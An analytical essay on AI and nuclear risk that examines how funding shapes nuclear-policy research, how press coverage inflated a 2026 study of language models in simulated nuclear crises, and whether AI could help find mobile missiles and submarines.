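Funding can skew a literature even when no one dishonestly shades the findings. A foundation can choose its questions in good faith, and every article it pays for can be accurate, while the literature as a whole still leaves out half the subject.

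### What donors buy in nuclear policy research

The fullest evidence about funding comes from Egeland and Pelopidas's *No such thing as a free donation?* (2022). They combined the top 40 foreign policy think tanks and the top 40 defense think tanks from a University of Pennsylvania ranking, which gave 53 institutions. They dropped seven that published too little about their donors, and Transparency International because it works on corruption. They searched the donor lists of the remaining 45 for companies that build or maintain nuclear weapon systems and for 39 governments that rely on their own or an ally's nuclear deterrent.

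Such companies gave to 58% of the think tanks, such governments to 91%, and both to 56%. Egeland and Pelopidas conclude that all 45 took money from at least one of these sources, but their percentages account for only 42 (26 + 41 − 25). The other three may be institutes that belong to a government, and the abstract says "effectively all" rather than "all". The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, which the ranking placed first in defense, disclosed receiving between $1.57 million and $3.56 million from eleven of the companies for fiscal 2018. Other donations were small. Few think tanks publish exact amounts, so nobody can calculate the share of the field's income that comes from these donors.

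To learn how funding affects analysts' work, Egeland and Pelopidas interviewed nine current or former think tank analysts and four people who had managed grants for governments, a contractor and a foundation. They chose people who could reveal how influence works, without trying to represent the whole field. Direct censorship was rare, though one senior researcher had resigned after a director cancelled a project under pressure from its main funder. All but one or two of the analysts admitted to censoring themselves. A contractor's grant manager said the company hoped recipients would think twice before contradicting its interests. Egeland and Pelopidas attach most importance to what they call filtering, which means that donors largely decide which analysts get paid to write, though they seldom change what an analyst writes.

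These interviews are good evidence that funding influences analysts' work, but the pressure they describe is the opposite of what the sceptics' theory predicts. The analysts held back criticism of deterrence and proposals for disarmament. If the same donors influence work on AI in the same way, one would expect them to discourage warnings that embarrass governments and arms companies.

But the study could not have detected the opposite pressure. Egeland and Pelopidas left out donors who want to abolish nuclear weapons because they judged, from interviews and donor lists, that these donors gave very little by comparison. They also left out universities, where much of the work on AI is done, and their data predate most of that work. In a shorter account, *Nuclear Weapons Stakeholders Threaten Independent Analysis*, Egeland and Pelopidas add that not all experts funded by these stakeholders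 produce biased work, and that they themselves rely on many of these think tanks.

Donors attached to the status quo could also favor alarm about AI. A report recommending that governments keep a human in the loop doesn't require them to change their arsenals, so it is much more comfortable for these donors than one that questions deterrence. The 2022 study lists the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which publishes warnings about AI, as a recipient of money from Canada and the Netherlands, both under American nuclear protection. If donors are more willing to fund criticism of AI than criticism of nuclear weapons, the literature could exaggerate AI's share of nuclear risk while understating the total. Nobody seems to have tested whether this happens.

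### Who pays for work on AI and nuclear weapons

There is no public register of grants for research on AI and nuclear weapons. Responsible Statecraft (2021) examined contractors' donations to think tanks that write on nuclear policy and found that most of these think tanks disclose nothing about the funding of particular programs. It is therefore possible to list the main funders and guess at their interests, but not to say how much each one gives.

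| Payer | Presence in the field | Likely interest |
|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Corporation of New York | Large foundation with a long record in nuclear policy | Reducing nuclear danger |
| MacArthur Foundation | Announced in 2021 that it would leave | Formerly the same |
| Donors influenced by effective altruism, a movement that looks for where money does most good | Pay for work on catastrophic risks, including AI and nuclear war | Finding and reducing the largest risks |
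| Governments that rely on deterrence | Gave to 91% of the think tanks in the 2022 study | Defending current policy, and fielding AI |
| Arms contractors | Gave to 58% | Selling weapons and, increasingly, software |
| AI companies | Supply the models, and sometimes study them | Selling AI |

The sceptics' suspicion is most plausible for the foundations and the effective-altruist donors. These funders entered the field because they thought the danger was large, and an applicant who expects to show that it is small is in effect advising them to spend their money elsewhere. But donors looking for the largest risks also need to know which risks are small.

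Horowitz's article on strategic stability counts against the theory that such donors pay for alarming findings. It contains the most careful statement of the sceptical position, and it acknowledges support from the Carnegie Corporation. The corporation also published Mian and Glaser's complaint about boosterism. Two examples can't establish that its grants are neutral, but they show that it supports sceptical work as well as alarming work.

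MacArthur's departure does not suggest that it rewarded alarm, either. According to Egeland and Pelopidas, MacArthur was one of only two large foundations in the field, and it left because its grants had too little impact. Onderco (2025), in *Civil Society and Nuclear Risk Reduction*, adds that the Hewlett Foundation also left for lack of measurable progress, and that the Ford and W. Alton Jones foundations had decided as early as the 1990s that charity could change little in nuclear policy. These exits may still have affected which subjects researchers chose. A nuclear specialist who has lost a grant and sees newer donors spending on AI has a reason to write about AI and nuclear weapons together. That would produce more articles on the subject without making any of them wrong.

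No published study appears to have compared conclusions about AI and nuclear war by funding source. The nearest equivalent is a study of the Ukraine debate. In *Defense Contractor Funded Think Tanks Dominate Ukraine Debate*, Freeman (2023) reports a clear correlation between arms-industry funding of think tanks and policy recommendations that would benefit the funders, and says that the media relied disproportionately on commentary from think tanks with such funding. Freeman did not try to establish that the money caused the recommendations. The Quincy Institute, which published the brief, itself advocates military restraint.

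A similar study of articles on AI would need readers to rate each article's conclusions without knowing who funded it. Even then, a correlation between funding and conclusions might mean only that donors choose authors who already agree with them. In that case, the authors would not have slanted their work, but someone who read only that literature would still get a one-sided picture.

### Twenty-one games and a headline

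It is easier to check how others report a study's figures than to check anyone's motives. Payne's widely covered 2026 study at King's College London is a good example.

Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear superpowers. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each side announced a non-binding intention and chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, without seeing the other's choice. The simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident. Twelve games had a deadline, and every game ended with a winner. In at least one scenario, a player was told that its opportunity might not come again.

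| Share of games in which the model... | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| made nuclear signals, such as alerts | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| threatened a strategic nuclear strike | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The famous 95% figure is the share of games in which at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. It is higher than any figure in the table because it counts a game if either player used them. The 21 games had two players each, and Payne's percentages imply that 32 of the 42 players, or 76%, used such weapons. If each side had a 76% chance of doing so independently of the other, at least one would in 1 − 0.24², or about 94%, of games. The 95% figure is therefore roughly what one would expect if each player refrained about a quarter of the time.

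GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in every game with a deadline and in 17% of games without one. The accident rule caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars, and only Gemini ever chose all-out war deliberately. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games, so they may also have raised the count of tactical use.

Payne called the results "sobering" in *Shall we play a game?*, a post published the day the paper came out. Ten days later, King's College London issued a press release titled *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026). The release also quotes Payne as saying that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of games. Both figures are in the paper, which found nuclear signalling by both sides in 95% of games as well. The release's title was milder than the research, because anyone who read only the title would have thought that the models had merely made threats.

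Some press coverage then made Payne's results sound more alarming than they were. Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* opens by saying that models "launched nuclear strikes", which is accurate if one includes tactical strikes. It also wrongly attributes Gemini's 79% rate of tactical use to GPT-5.2, and says that no model ever chose to de-escalate, although Payne found that the models sometimes reduced the violence but never offered a concession. Jacobs, in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, describes accidents that the simulation imposed in 86% of games as cases in which the models exceeded their own reasoning. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* is more careful, giving the count as 20 of 21 games and explaining that GPT-5.2's two all-out wars were accidents.

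The errors in the first two articles all make the models look more dangerous, as one would expect if the press favors drama. But three articles are too few to show a general pattern, and the most startling number came from the paper itself. An earlier article, Discover Magazine's *AI Wargames More Likely to End in Nuclear Attack*, is less excusable. It concluded from the 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues that AI systems are more likely than humans to use nuclear weapons, but that experiment had no human players, and nuclear use in it was rare.

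### What the critics found when they changed the game

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the "alarming headlines" on the models' training text, which they think contains far more about coercion and deterrence than about how to calm a crisis.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect instead that escalation comes from the rules. They put AI players in charge of two nuclear states with an old border dispute and let them set their own goals. The players avoided war, though they carried out nuclear demonstrations. When League and Dawson gave one side additional tactical nuclear weapons, the players again avoided war, this time without the demonstrations. League and Dawson then told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players began using nuclear weapons.

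League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their players wrote their own moves, whereas Payne's chose from a menu, and League and Dawson say they do not know whether the menu or the goal caused the difference in results. Their result is also less reassuring than it may sound, because a military staff that consulted a model in a war would normally tell it what the government wanted to achieve.

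Leo Keay, writing for RUSI, argues that the King's study offers little insight into how real wars escalate because its scenarios are so abstract. He builds simulations around American strategy, including a war over Taiwan in 2030, supplies the model with doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames, and makes it explicitly weigh escalation against restraint. Over hundreds of runs, nuclear use tended to occur when one side was about to lose the conventional war in the region. It usually stayed limited, and most wars ended in stalemate, a pause or bargaining.

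Keay's scenarios are closer to situations that governments plan for, but his article gives no rate of nuclear use to compare with Payne's. He reports that human tabletop exercises led him to similar conclusions, but he had built insights from such exercises into the simulations, so the agreement is weaker support than it seems. The two men's results also differ less than the criticism suggests, since Payne also found that limited nuclear use was common and all-out war rare. Keay's main contribution is to ask when nuclear use becomes tempting, which is more useful than asking how often it occurs in an invented crisis.

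### One answer at a time

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, which researchers at CSIS and the company Scale AI completed in August 2026, is a larger test with a very different result. Two specialists wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. Eight models recommended actions for various real countries, answering each version of a question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force.

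Every model recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers on escalation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models recommended nuclear threats more often, in 8% to 22% of answers. GPT-5.2 was tested in both studies, so a newer model version can't explain the contrast with its 64% in Payne's games.

Much of the contrast comes from the units. Payne counted games, and each game contained about 31 decisions by the two sides together. If *p* is the chance of nuclear use at one decision and *n* is the number of decisions, then

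**chance of at least one nuclear use in a game = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

With *p* at 2% and *n* at 31, this is 47%. To get 95%, *p* has to be about 9%. A fairer comparison is therefore 9% per decision against less than 2%, a gap of perhaps fivefold. The calculation assumes that decisions are independent, which is only roughly true, because a player under nuclear attack is more likely to use nuclear weapons. Possible causes of the remaining gap include the deadlines, the need for a winner, and an opponent who hits back.

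The benchmark also includes a small test of whether the menu of options affects the models' choices. Jensen and colleagues repeated a sample of the questions and let the models reject every option and write their own. The models did so 40 times, and only one of those proposals had a nuclear element. This fits League and Dawson's suspicion about menus, although most of the 40 proposals were about subjects other than escalation, where one would not expect a nuclear strike anyway.

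The results here also included numbers that could have made alarming headlines. The share of answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons was 31% when the model advised North Korea and about 10% when it advised the United States. All five answers to the same question agreed only 43% of the time, and for 24% of the escalation questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

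### What the games say about real states

Neither study shows how likely a government is to use nuclear weapons. The players had no population to protect and nothing to fear, and every crisis in Payne's games had a winner. Jensen and colleagues did not ask human experts the same questions, so nobody knows whether 2% is more or less than experts would recommend.

The record since 1945 is also inconsistent with reading the 95% as the chance that real leaders would use nuclear weapons in a crisis. Suppose there have been five crises in which nuclear use was a real possibility. If leaders behaved like Payne's models, the chance that all five would end without it would be 0.05⁵, or about one in three million. Payne suggests that the norm against nuclear use may be weaker than it looks, because the world has seen only the crises that happened to end well. Luck could plausibly explain the record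 if the risk were moderate, since a 10% chance of nuclear use per crisis would leave a 59% chance of getting through all five, but not if the risk were 95%.

The games can show how a model might behave as an adviser. Its advice may change when someone adds a deadline or tells it to win, or for no visible reason, and a buyer would want to know about these faults. Payne himself writes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions, and he treats the games mainly as a way to study machine reasoning. A report can use them to argue for testing an AI adviser without overstating the risk, but an article that presents them as a forecast of war does overstate it.

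### What campaigners repeat

Evidence on advocates is the thinnest, and some of it concerns money rather than AI. Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) called Egeland and Pelopidas's think tank study a "shocking revelation" of the influence of arms companies. CND said that projects were dropped after a firm linked to nuclear weapons gave money. Egeland and Pelopidas describe one researcher's cancelled project and do not say that its funder was a company. CND did repeat their caveat that the donations might be a small part of a think tank's income, so this is fairly ordinary exaggeration.

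Advocacy groups do not always distort the articles they repeat. In September 2025 Politico published Hirsh's *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*. An anti-nuclear group reposted it and placed two passages above the article, both more sober than the title. One described how hard it has become to keep nuclear targeting decisions separate from conventional ones. In the other, Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists complained that the Pentagon seemed to have no standing guidance on AI in nuclear command.

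Scholars can also strengthen a claim when they summarize it. Payne writes that the 2024 comparison by Lamparth and colleagues found language models "significantly more aggressive" than human experts. The benchmark paper reports the same result more cautiously, stating that models "can be more aggressive" in a game without nuclear options.

Claims are hard to sort by motive because a determined sceptic can find one behind almost any publication. In October 2026, Slovic and Lin argued in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current AI could help start a war by magnifying human blind spots, speeding up escalation and flooding leaders with information. The article appeared in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which Egeland and Pelopidas single out because it accepts no money from governments or companies involved in nuclear weapons. Funding from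 those sources therefore can't explain the warning. But the *Bulletin* also sets the Doomsday Clock, so a sceptic could say it has an interest in raising alarm.

### Why a motive does not refute an argument

A financial interest in alarming findings would not weaken Lin's point about the 1979 training tape, because anyone can check his reasoning for flaws. An author's motives matter when readers have to take something on trust, such as an expert's estimate of a probability or an official's account of a secret system.

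Even then, discounting a biased source should not make anyone believe the opposite of what it claims. In the example below, which uses invented figures, a reader starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that AI adds a large nuclear risk, and then reads one report.

| Type of author | Chance of an alarming report if the risk is large | Chance if it is small | Reader's belief after an alarming report | Belief after a calm report |
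|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Under pressure to alarm | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| Alarmed whatever the facts | 100% | 100% | 50% | – |

An alarming report from the author under pressure should still raise the reader's belief, though by much less than one from a careful author would. An alarming report from the author who is always alarmed should leave the belief at its starting point of 50%, and bias alone never pushes it lower. A calm report is especially informative when its author has an incentive to sound alarmed, and a warning likewise deserves extra weight when it comes from someone who profits from reassurance.

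If funders pay only for studies of danger, readers will see every good argument that AI is dangerous and few of the good arguments that it is not. They should then discount the literature, even if each argument in it is sound. The hundredth article warning of danger would add little, because this funding would have produced it whether or not the risk was high. Readers would learn more from looking for missing research, such as a study of how many false alarms a better detector would prevent, than from counting articles.

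How closely to examine a study's funding depends on how easily outsiders can check the work. *When Is It Okay to Ban Research (Funding)* describes a campaign in which more than 800 academics asked universities to refuse fossil-fuel money for climate research. In climate science, measurements can expose a bad result, whoever paid for it. Researchers on AI and nuclear war have little data, and much of the relevant information is secret, so their readers have to take more on trust and have more reason to ask who funded the work.

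Contrary views on this subject also get published. Horowitz's doubts appeared in a leading security journal, RUSI ran Keay's defense of AI simulation, and Schwartz and Horowitz published the largely undramatic answers of the British MPs they questioned. These examples justify trusting alarming expert judgments somewhat less, but they give no reason to discount arguments that readers can check for themselves.

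### Who gains from reassurance

The same test applies to people who say the risk is small. Northrop Grumman, which funded 12 of the 45 think tanks in the 2022 study, would gain if officials believed that its software for filtering missile tracks makes warning safer. The officials could be right to believe that, but they should want to see the software's error rates.

Egeland and Pelopidas say that the Heritage Foundation, which published Peters's case for using language models to study escalation, has taken money from the arms maker Raytheon, though it may no longer do so. The merit of Peters's proposal depends on whether the models give useful answers, so the benchmark's unstable results are a better objection to it than Heritage's funding.

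Some commercial interests also favor alarm. A contractor can sell AI by warning that Russia or China will field it first, and a commander can use the same warning to ask Congress for money. This alarm is about falling behind, and it encourages the adoption that other authors warn against. The benchmark's sponsors have mixed interests. CSIS takes money from arms companies, and Scale AI sells its services to the Pentagon, so both might welcome the finding that models nearly always avoid nuclear use. But Scale AI also evaluates models, so it gains if customers decide they need more evaluation, which the paper recommends. Readers can examine the benchmark for bias themselves because Jensen and colleagues released the questions and the answers.

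Military organizations are the hardest to assess because they know the most about how AI performs in nuclear systems, have strong reasons to say that it is under control, and can classify the evidence. When an officer says that a secret system has passed its tests, outsiders cannot check, so the claim deserves at least as much skepticism as a campaigner's warning. Conduct that outsiders can see, such as the long American record of leaving launch decisions to people, is stronger evidence.

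## Can AI find submarines and mobile missiles well enough to threaten retaliation?

A government can leave every launch decision to humans and still lose its deterrent if AI helps an enemy find its hidden weapons in time to destroy them. This is the critics' best reply to the sceptics. Outsiders can check much of the argument because it depends more on speed, distance and physics than on secret procedures.

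Lieber and Press (2017) made the best-known version of the case in *The New Era of Counterforce*. States protect their nuclear weapons by hardening them (putting them in reinforced silos), concealing them and having many of them. Hardening has lost much of its value. According to their Belfer Center summary, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance by 2017. If an attacker aimed two warheads with the 2017 success rate at each of 200 silos, and misses were independent, about two silos would survive on average.

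That was mostly due to better navigation and guidance, not AI. But states that can't rely on silos have to rely more on concealment, and machine learning is well suited to finding hidden things in large amounts of data. Lieber and Press argued in 2017 that radar satellites, drones, ground sensors and faster processing were all making it harder to hide. They still considered finding mobile missiles a major challenge, though, and the American-led coalition had enormous trouble finding Iraq's in the 1991 Gulf War.

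### Five steps from a sensor to a strike

To destroy a missile launcher on the road, an attacker has to detect a vehicle, identify it as a launcher, track it, pass its position to a weapon, and strike before it has moved too far. AI speeds up some of these steps much more than others.

| Step | What limits it | What AI changes |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Number and type of sensors, darkness, cloud | Little, though it can point sensors at likely places |
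| Identify | Similar vehicles, decoys, too few analysts | A lot, if the software is accurate |
| Track | Gaps in coverage | Can connect sightings from different sensors, but can't fill a gap |
| Pass on | Communications, human approval | Prepares target data faster |
| Strike | The weapon's flight time | Little, unless the weapon can change its aim in flight |

Detection depends mainly on hardware, as Fetter and Sankaran show in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (2024). Satellites that take ordinary photographs need daylight and fairly clear skies, so they can work about 30% of the time on average over land. Fetter and Sankaran checked the 2021 weather at two American submarine bases and two bomber bases, and found that a satellite could have photographed all four at once in only 64 of the year's 8,760 hours.

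Radar works at night and through clouds. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) produces detailed images by using a satellite's own motion to imitate a much larger antenna. Another radar mode detects moving vehicles because their motion slightly shifts the frequency of the echo. In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that 21 large radar satellites for tracking mobile launchers would cost $33 billion to $46 billion to design and build. Even under the most optimistic assumptions, the satellites could have observed a fairly fast vehicle only 67% of the time.

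Radar satellites are now much cheaper. The Finnish company ICEYE has built SAR satellites for $5 million to $10 million each, but Fetter and Sankaran estimate that such a satellite covers only about a hundredth as much ground per orbit as those in the 2007 study. Matching the 21 large satellites would therefore take roughly 2,100 small ones, at about $10 billion to $21 billion before launch and operating costs. That is still cheaper than the large satellites, but by much less than the price of one small satellite suggests. Fetter and Sankaran think hundreds or thousands of small radar satellites could monitor the Earth's surface persistently.

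AI helps more with analyzing satellite images than with collecting them. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment says that the United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can process. Images for training AI are easy to get, since China parades its missile launchers through Beijing. He thinks AI could shrink the area an attacker has to search by orders of magnitude. By 2018, the American military had a research program to train software to find signs that North Korea or another adversary was preparing to launch a missile.

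A launcher is easiest to identify when it leaves its base, and an attacker who tracked it continuously from there wouldn't have to pick it out of traffic. If the attacker noticed the crew preparing to leave, they could try to strike while the launcher was still parked and would then have little need to track it on the move.

### How far a launcher can drive

Winter-Levy says that most unclassified models assume the attacker will bombard the whole area where a launcher might be. The arithmetic is simple. In a delay *t*, a launcher moving at speed *v* can travel a distance *vt*, so it could be anywhere in a circle of area π(*vt*)². A warhead that destroys launchers within a radius *r* covers an area of π*r*². Dividing one area by the other gives

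**warheads needed per launcher ≈ (vt / r)²**

Suppose a launcher drives at 40 km/h and a warhead destroys it within 4 km. After 30 minutes the launcher can be 20 km away, so the attacker needs about 25 warheads to destroy it. One warhead is enough after 3 minutes, when the launcher can be only 2 km away. Against 100 launchers, the attacker would need 2,500 warheads after 30 minutes and 100 after 3 minutes. The New START treaty allowed the United States 1,550 deployed warheads, too few for the larger attack, which would cover about 126,000 square kilometers, slightly more than the area of North Korea.

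Because the formula squares the delay, halving the delay cuts the number of warheads needed by three-quarters. This is the best mathematical argument for worrying about AI. But the formula also squares the launcher's speed, so if the crew drives at 80 km/h instead of 40, the 30-minute attack needs 100 warheads per launcher.

The delay also includes the weapon's flight, which AI does little to shorten. A land-based missile takes up to 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. Pimpale (2026) estimates in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a submarine-launched missile on a low trajectory could cover 2,000 km in 10 minutes. The table uses the same speed and lethal radius as before, and assumes AI cuts the time between the last sighting and the launch from 20 minutes to 2.

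| Weapon's flight time | Warheads per launcher without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 69 | 28 |
| 10 minutes | 25 | 4 |
| 1 minute, from a weapon already nearby | 12 | 1 |

A tenfold gain in processing speed thus cuts the number of warheads needed by a factor of about 2.4 if the attacker uses a long-range missile, and about 6 if it fires from a nearby submarine. One warhead is enough only when the weapon is already close to its target. These figures support Horowitz's point, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, that an attacker would have to hit the launchers before they moved.

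Pranay Vaddi, a former arms control official, suggests in his ChinaTalk interview that the United States could keep conventional weapons circling near the launchers, ready to strike on command. That would remove most of the flight time and free nuclear warheads for other targets. But a conventional warhead might have to land within 20 meters of a launcher, and after even a 3-minute delay, it would take 10,000 such warheads to cover the area the launcher could have reached. The weapon would have to survive over enemy territory and use its own sensors to find and follow the launcher, so AI would matter most in the final stage of the attack.

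The formula assumes that the launcher can drive in any direction, but a heavy missile truck mostly needs roads or firm ground, so an attacker with a good map could rule out much of the circle. It also assumes that the last sighting was exactly right, and any error widens the circle the attacker has to cover. Circular blast areas leave gaps unless they overlap, which in practice means using about a fifth more warheads. The formula also doesn't account for tunnels or for crews that park under bridges.

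### Nets, decoys and software that errs

Even an accurate program for finding mobile missiles can raise mostly false alarms, because ordinary trucks far outnumber launchers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 launchers share the roads with 500,000 ordinary trucks, and a program classifies 99% of both correctly. It finds 99 launchers but also labels about 5,000 ordinary trucks as launchers, so only about one alert in 50 is right. For half the alerts to be right, the program could mislabel no more than about one truck in 5,000. Fetter and Sankaran likewise conclude that the software may have to be extraordinarily accurate even if nobody is trying to fool it.

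Countries with mobile missiles will try to keep them hidden. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile intercontinental missile that would travel in a vehicle outwardly identical to a common semi-truck. Hundreds of thousands of these trucks were on Soviet roads. According to Fetter and Sankaran, analysts could not have told the missile vehicles from the ordinary trucks even in the sharpest satellite images. They also expect that AI could generate fake radio transmissions for a few hundred cheap decoy transmitters, which would hide the real transmitter from satellites that locate launchers by their signals.

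Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official interviewed with Winter-Levy, describes simpler measures from a paper by the researcher Thomas MacDonald. A government can hang netting over roads, build dummy launchers, or destroy some of the satellites in a war. If four convincing dummies accompany each launcher, the attacker has five times as many targets, and faster processing doesn't reduce that number unless the software can recognize the dummies.

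Software can also fail without any deliberate deception. Fetter and Sankaran cite an experimental Air Force program that learned to recognize missiles from data taken at an oblique angle. When testers gave it data from almost directly overhead, it was right 25% of the time but reported 90% confidence. A commander who trusted that confidence figure would have greatly overestimated how many targets the program could identify.

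An opponent can cause such failures on purpose. Researchers have shown that changes to an image too small for a person to notice can make a program misclassify it. The same change often works on other programs, including ones whose inner workings the attacker has never seen. In 2020 one team defeated 13 recently proposed defenses against the technique. Most of this evidence comes from civilian software that is now several years old, and newer programs may resist these attacks. Fetter and Sankaran report that researchers have found neither an attack that always works nor a defense that always does. So neither a launcher crew nor its attacker can be sure whether the crew's camouflage will fool the software.

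But that uncertainty hurts the attacker more, because the attacker has to act on the result and gets only one chance. Governments may keep their best tricks for wartime, so software that has tracked launchers through years of exercises might still fail in a real attack. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi missiles broke up as they came down, and the debris confused the American Patriot defense system. The U.S. Army needed eleven software changes to make Patriot work against those missiles, whereas a country launching a disarming nuclear strike would not have time to make even one.

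Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, takes the argument furthest. By Lalwani's account, he thinks that states could use AI to improve deception enough to offset its benefits for surveillance. Winter-Levy adds that Geist considers some of the searcher's problems too hard for any computer, but isn't sure he would go that far himself. Geist's point about deception is easier to accept, since states can test their camouflage against the same software that searches for launchers. It is less clear that deception will keep up. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) treats mobile missiles and the hunt for them as two systems that evolve together, which suggests that each side will take the lead at times but not keep it.

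### Why destroying nearly everything may not be enough

Suppose an attacker gets all of this right and has a 95% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers. On average five survive. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all 100 is

**0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006, or 0.6%**

To have a 90% chance of destroying all the launchers, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.9% against each one. Sceptics can fairly cite this result as evidence that good surveillance is far from enough for a disarming strike.

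But they should not rely on the 0.6%, because the outcomes would not be independent. If the attacker uses the same program to identify every launcher, one successful disguise could save many of them at once, while a sound program would work on all of them. At the extreme, the program might have a 95% chance of working perfectly and a 5% chance of failing completely. The average would still be five survivors, but the attacker would now have a 95% chance of destroying every launcher.

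For a less extreme and more realistic example, suppose there is a 96% chance that the software works, which gives each launcher a 97% chance of being hit. In the other 4% of cases, the enemy has found a way to fool the software, and each launcher has only a 50% chance of being hit. About five launchers survive on average, as before. The chance of hitting every launcher rises to about 4.6%, almost eight times the chance when failures are independent. But there is also a 4% chance that about 50 launchers survive, which was practically impossible with independent failures.

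Shared software therefore makes both total success and wholesale failure more likely in a disarming strike. This might tempt a reckless leader more than a calculation that assumes independence suggests, but it should worry a cautious one, because nobody can measure the chance of a wholesale failure in advance. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe a report that an AI had located every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty, and she notes that nobody could test the plan first. Using separate programs and different sensors would reduce the risk of a wholesale failure but also bring the odds of total success back toward 0.6%.

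Winter-Levy describes two schools of thought on whether an attacker must destroy every weapon for a strike to be worthwhile. Most academics hold that destroying 90% of Russia's or China's weapons would achieve nothing worthwhile, because the remaining 10% would still devastate the United States. The other view, damage limitation, has long been American policy. Its supporters see a large difference between losing two cities and losing twenty, so they want to be able to destroy as many enemy weapons as possible. By that standard, AI could affect nuclear strategy well before it made a perfect strike possible.

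Missile defense also makes an imperfect strike more useful. If each surviving launcher fires one warhead and the defense stops 80% of those warheads, the chance that a given launcher gets a warhead through falls from 5% to 1%. The chance that none of the 100 launchers gets one through is then 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. But Winter-Levy says a system that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles could cost about $3.5 trillion over twenty years, and he does not expect it to stop an arsenal the size of Russia's. Decoy warheads are usually much cheaper than extra interceptors.

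### Why submarines are harder to find

A single missile submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy, so missing even one submarine could ruin the whole strike. Submarines usually move slowly, which makes them comparatively easy to strike once found, but finding them is hard for reasons that have little to do with computing.

Seawater blocks nearly all radio waves and radar. Low-frequency sound travels a long way, but the ocean bends and distorts it. Listeners also have to pick out a submarine's faint noise from the sounds of waves, animals and a growing number of ships. Navies design propellers, hull coatings and machinery to reduce a submarine's noise. Nuclear submarines are sometimes so quiet that they collide underwater. Magnetic detectors can pick up a steel hull's disturbance of the Earth's magnetic field, but only at short range.

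AI can help separate a submarine's sound from the background. It can also combine sonar with magnetic readings, satellite radar and intercepted messages, and help a navy decide where to look next. Horowitz cites Task Force Ocean, an American naval research effort that collected ocean data and tried to train software to track better than people can. Better software, in effect, lets the same sensor detect a submarine from farther away.

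In a hypothetical example, a sensor that can detect a quiet submarine 5 km away covers about 79 square kilometers, so covering a search area of 10 million square miles (26 million square kilometers) would take about 330,000 sensors. If AI doubled the range, the number would fall to about 82,000. That would be a huge improvement, but the navy would still have to build and power tens of thousands of devices, protect them from sabotage and transmit their data. Software also can't detect a submarine's sound if it is too faint to register on a sensor at all.

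A navy needs fewer sensors if it places them where submarines have to pass. The best-known chokepoint is the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, which Soviet submarines crossed to reach the Atlantic. British and Chinese submarines also have to use known passages, whereas American ones have direct access to two oceans. But Horowitz thinks monitoring even the British and Chinese routes would take so many sensors that batteries and electronics, as well as AI, would have to improve.

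A detection at a chokepoint also goes out of date. A submarine moving at 5 knots, or about 9 km/h, could be anywhere within about 155,000 square kilometers after a day and 15 million after ten days. Underwater drones are the obvious candidates for following it, but a drone small enough to build in large numbers has little room for batteries, while a nuclear submarine can stay submerged for months. The drone must also be quiet enough to avoid detection. And because radio hardly works underwater, it has to surface or use sound to report what it has found, which takes time and may give it away. AI could let a drone operate for longer without instructions, but its battery would still limit how long it could follow a submarine.

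Satellites would avoid these problems if they could detect submarines. Pimpale expects a large constellation of synthetic aperture radar (SAR) satellites to find the surface wakes that submarines leave in certain conditions. According to Fetter and Sankaran, a shallow, fast submarine raises waves of 10 to 20 centimeters, which a satellite might detect if it focused on the right spot, but someone would already have to know where the submarine was. When the radar scans a large area, its resolution is about ten times worse. A submarine traveling at 5 knots and a depth of 100 meters leaves no detectable surface waves.

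Pimpale also proposes using satellites that fire laser pulses into the sea. He says these could find even a stationary submarine down to 200 meters, but acknowledges that they need clear weather. A captain could go deeper or stay under cloud. Fetter and Sankaran make the stronger argument about wakes, because a missile submarine on patrol has good reason to move slowly and stay deep.

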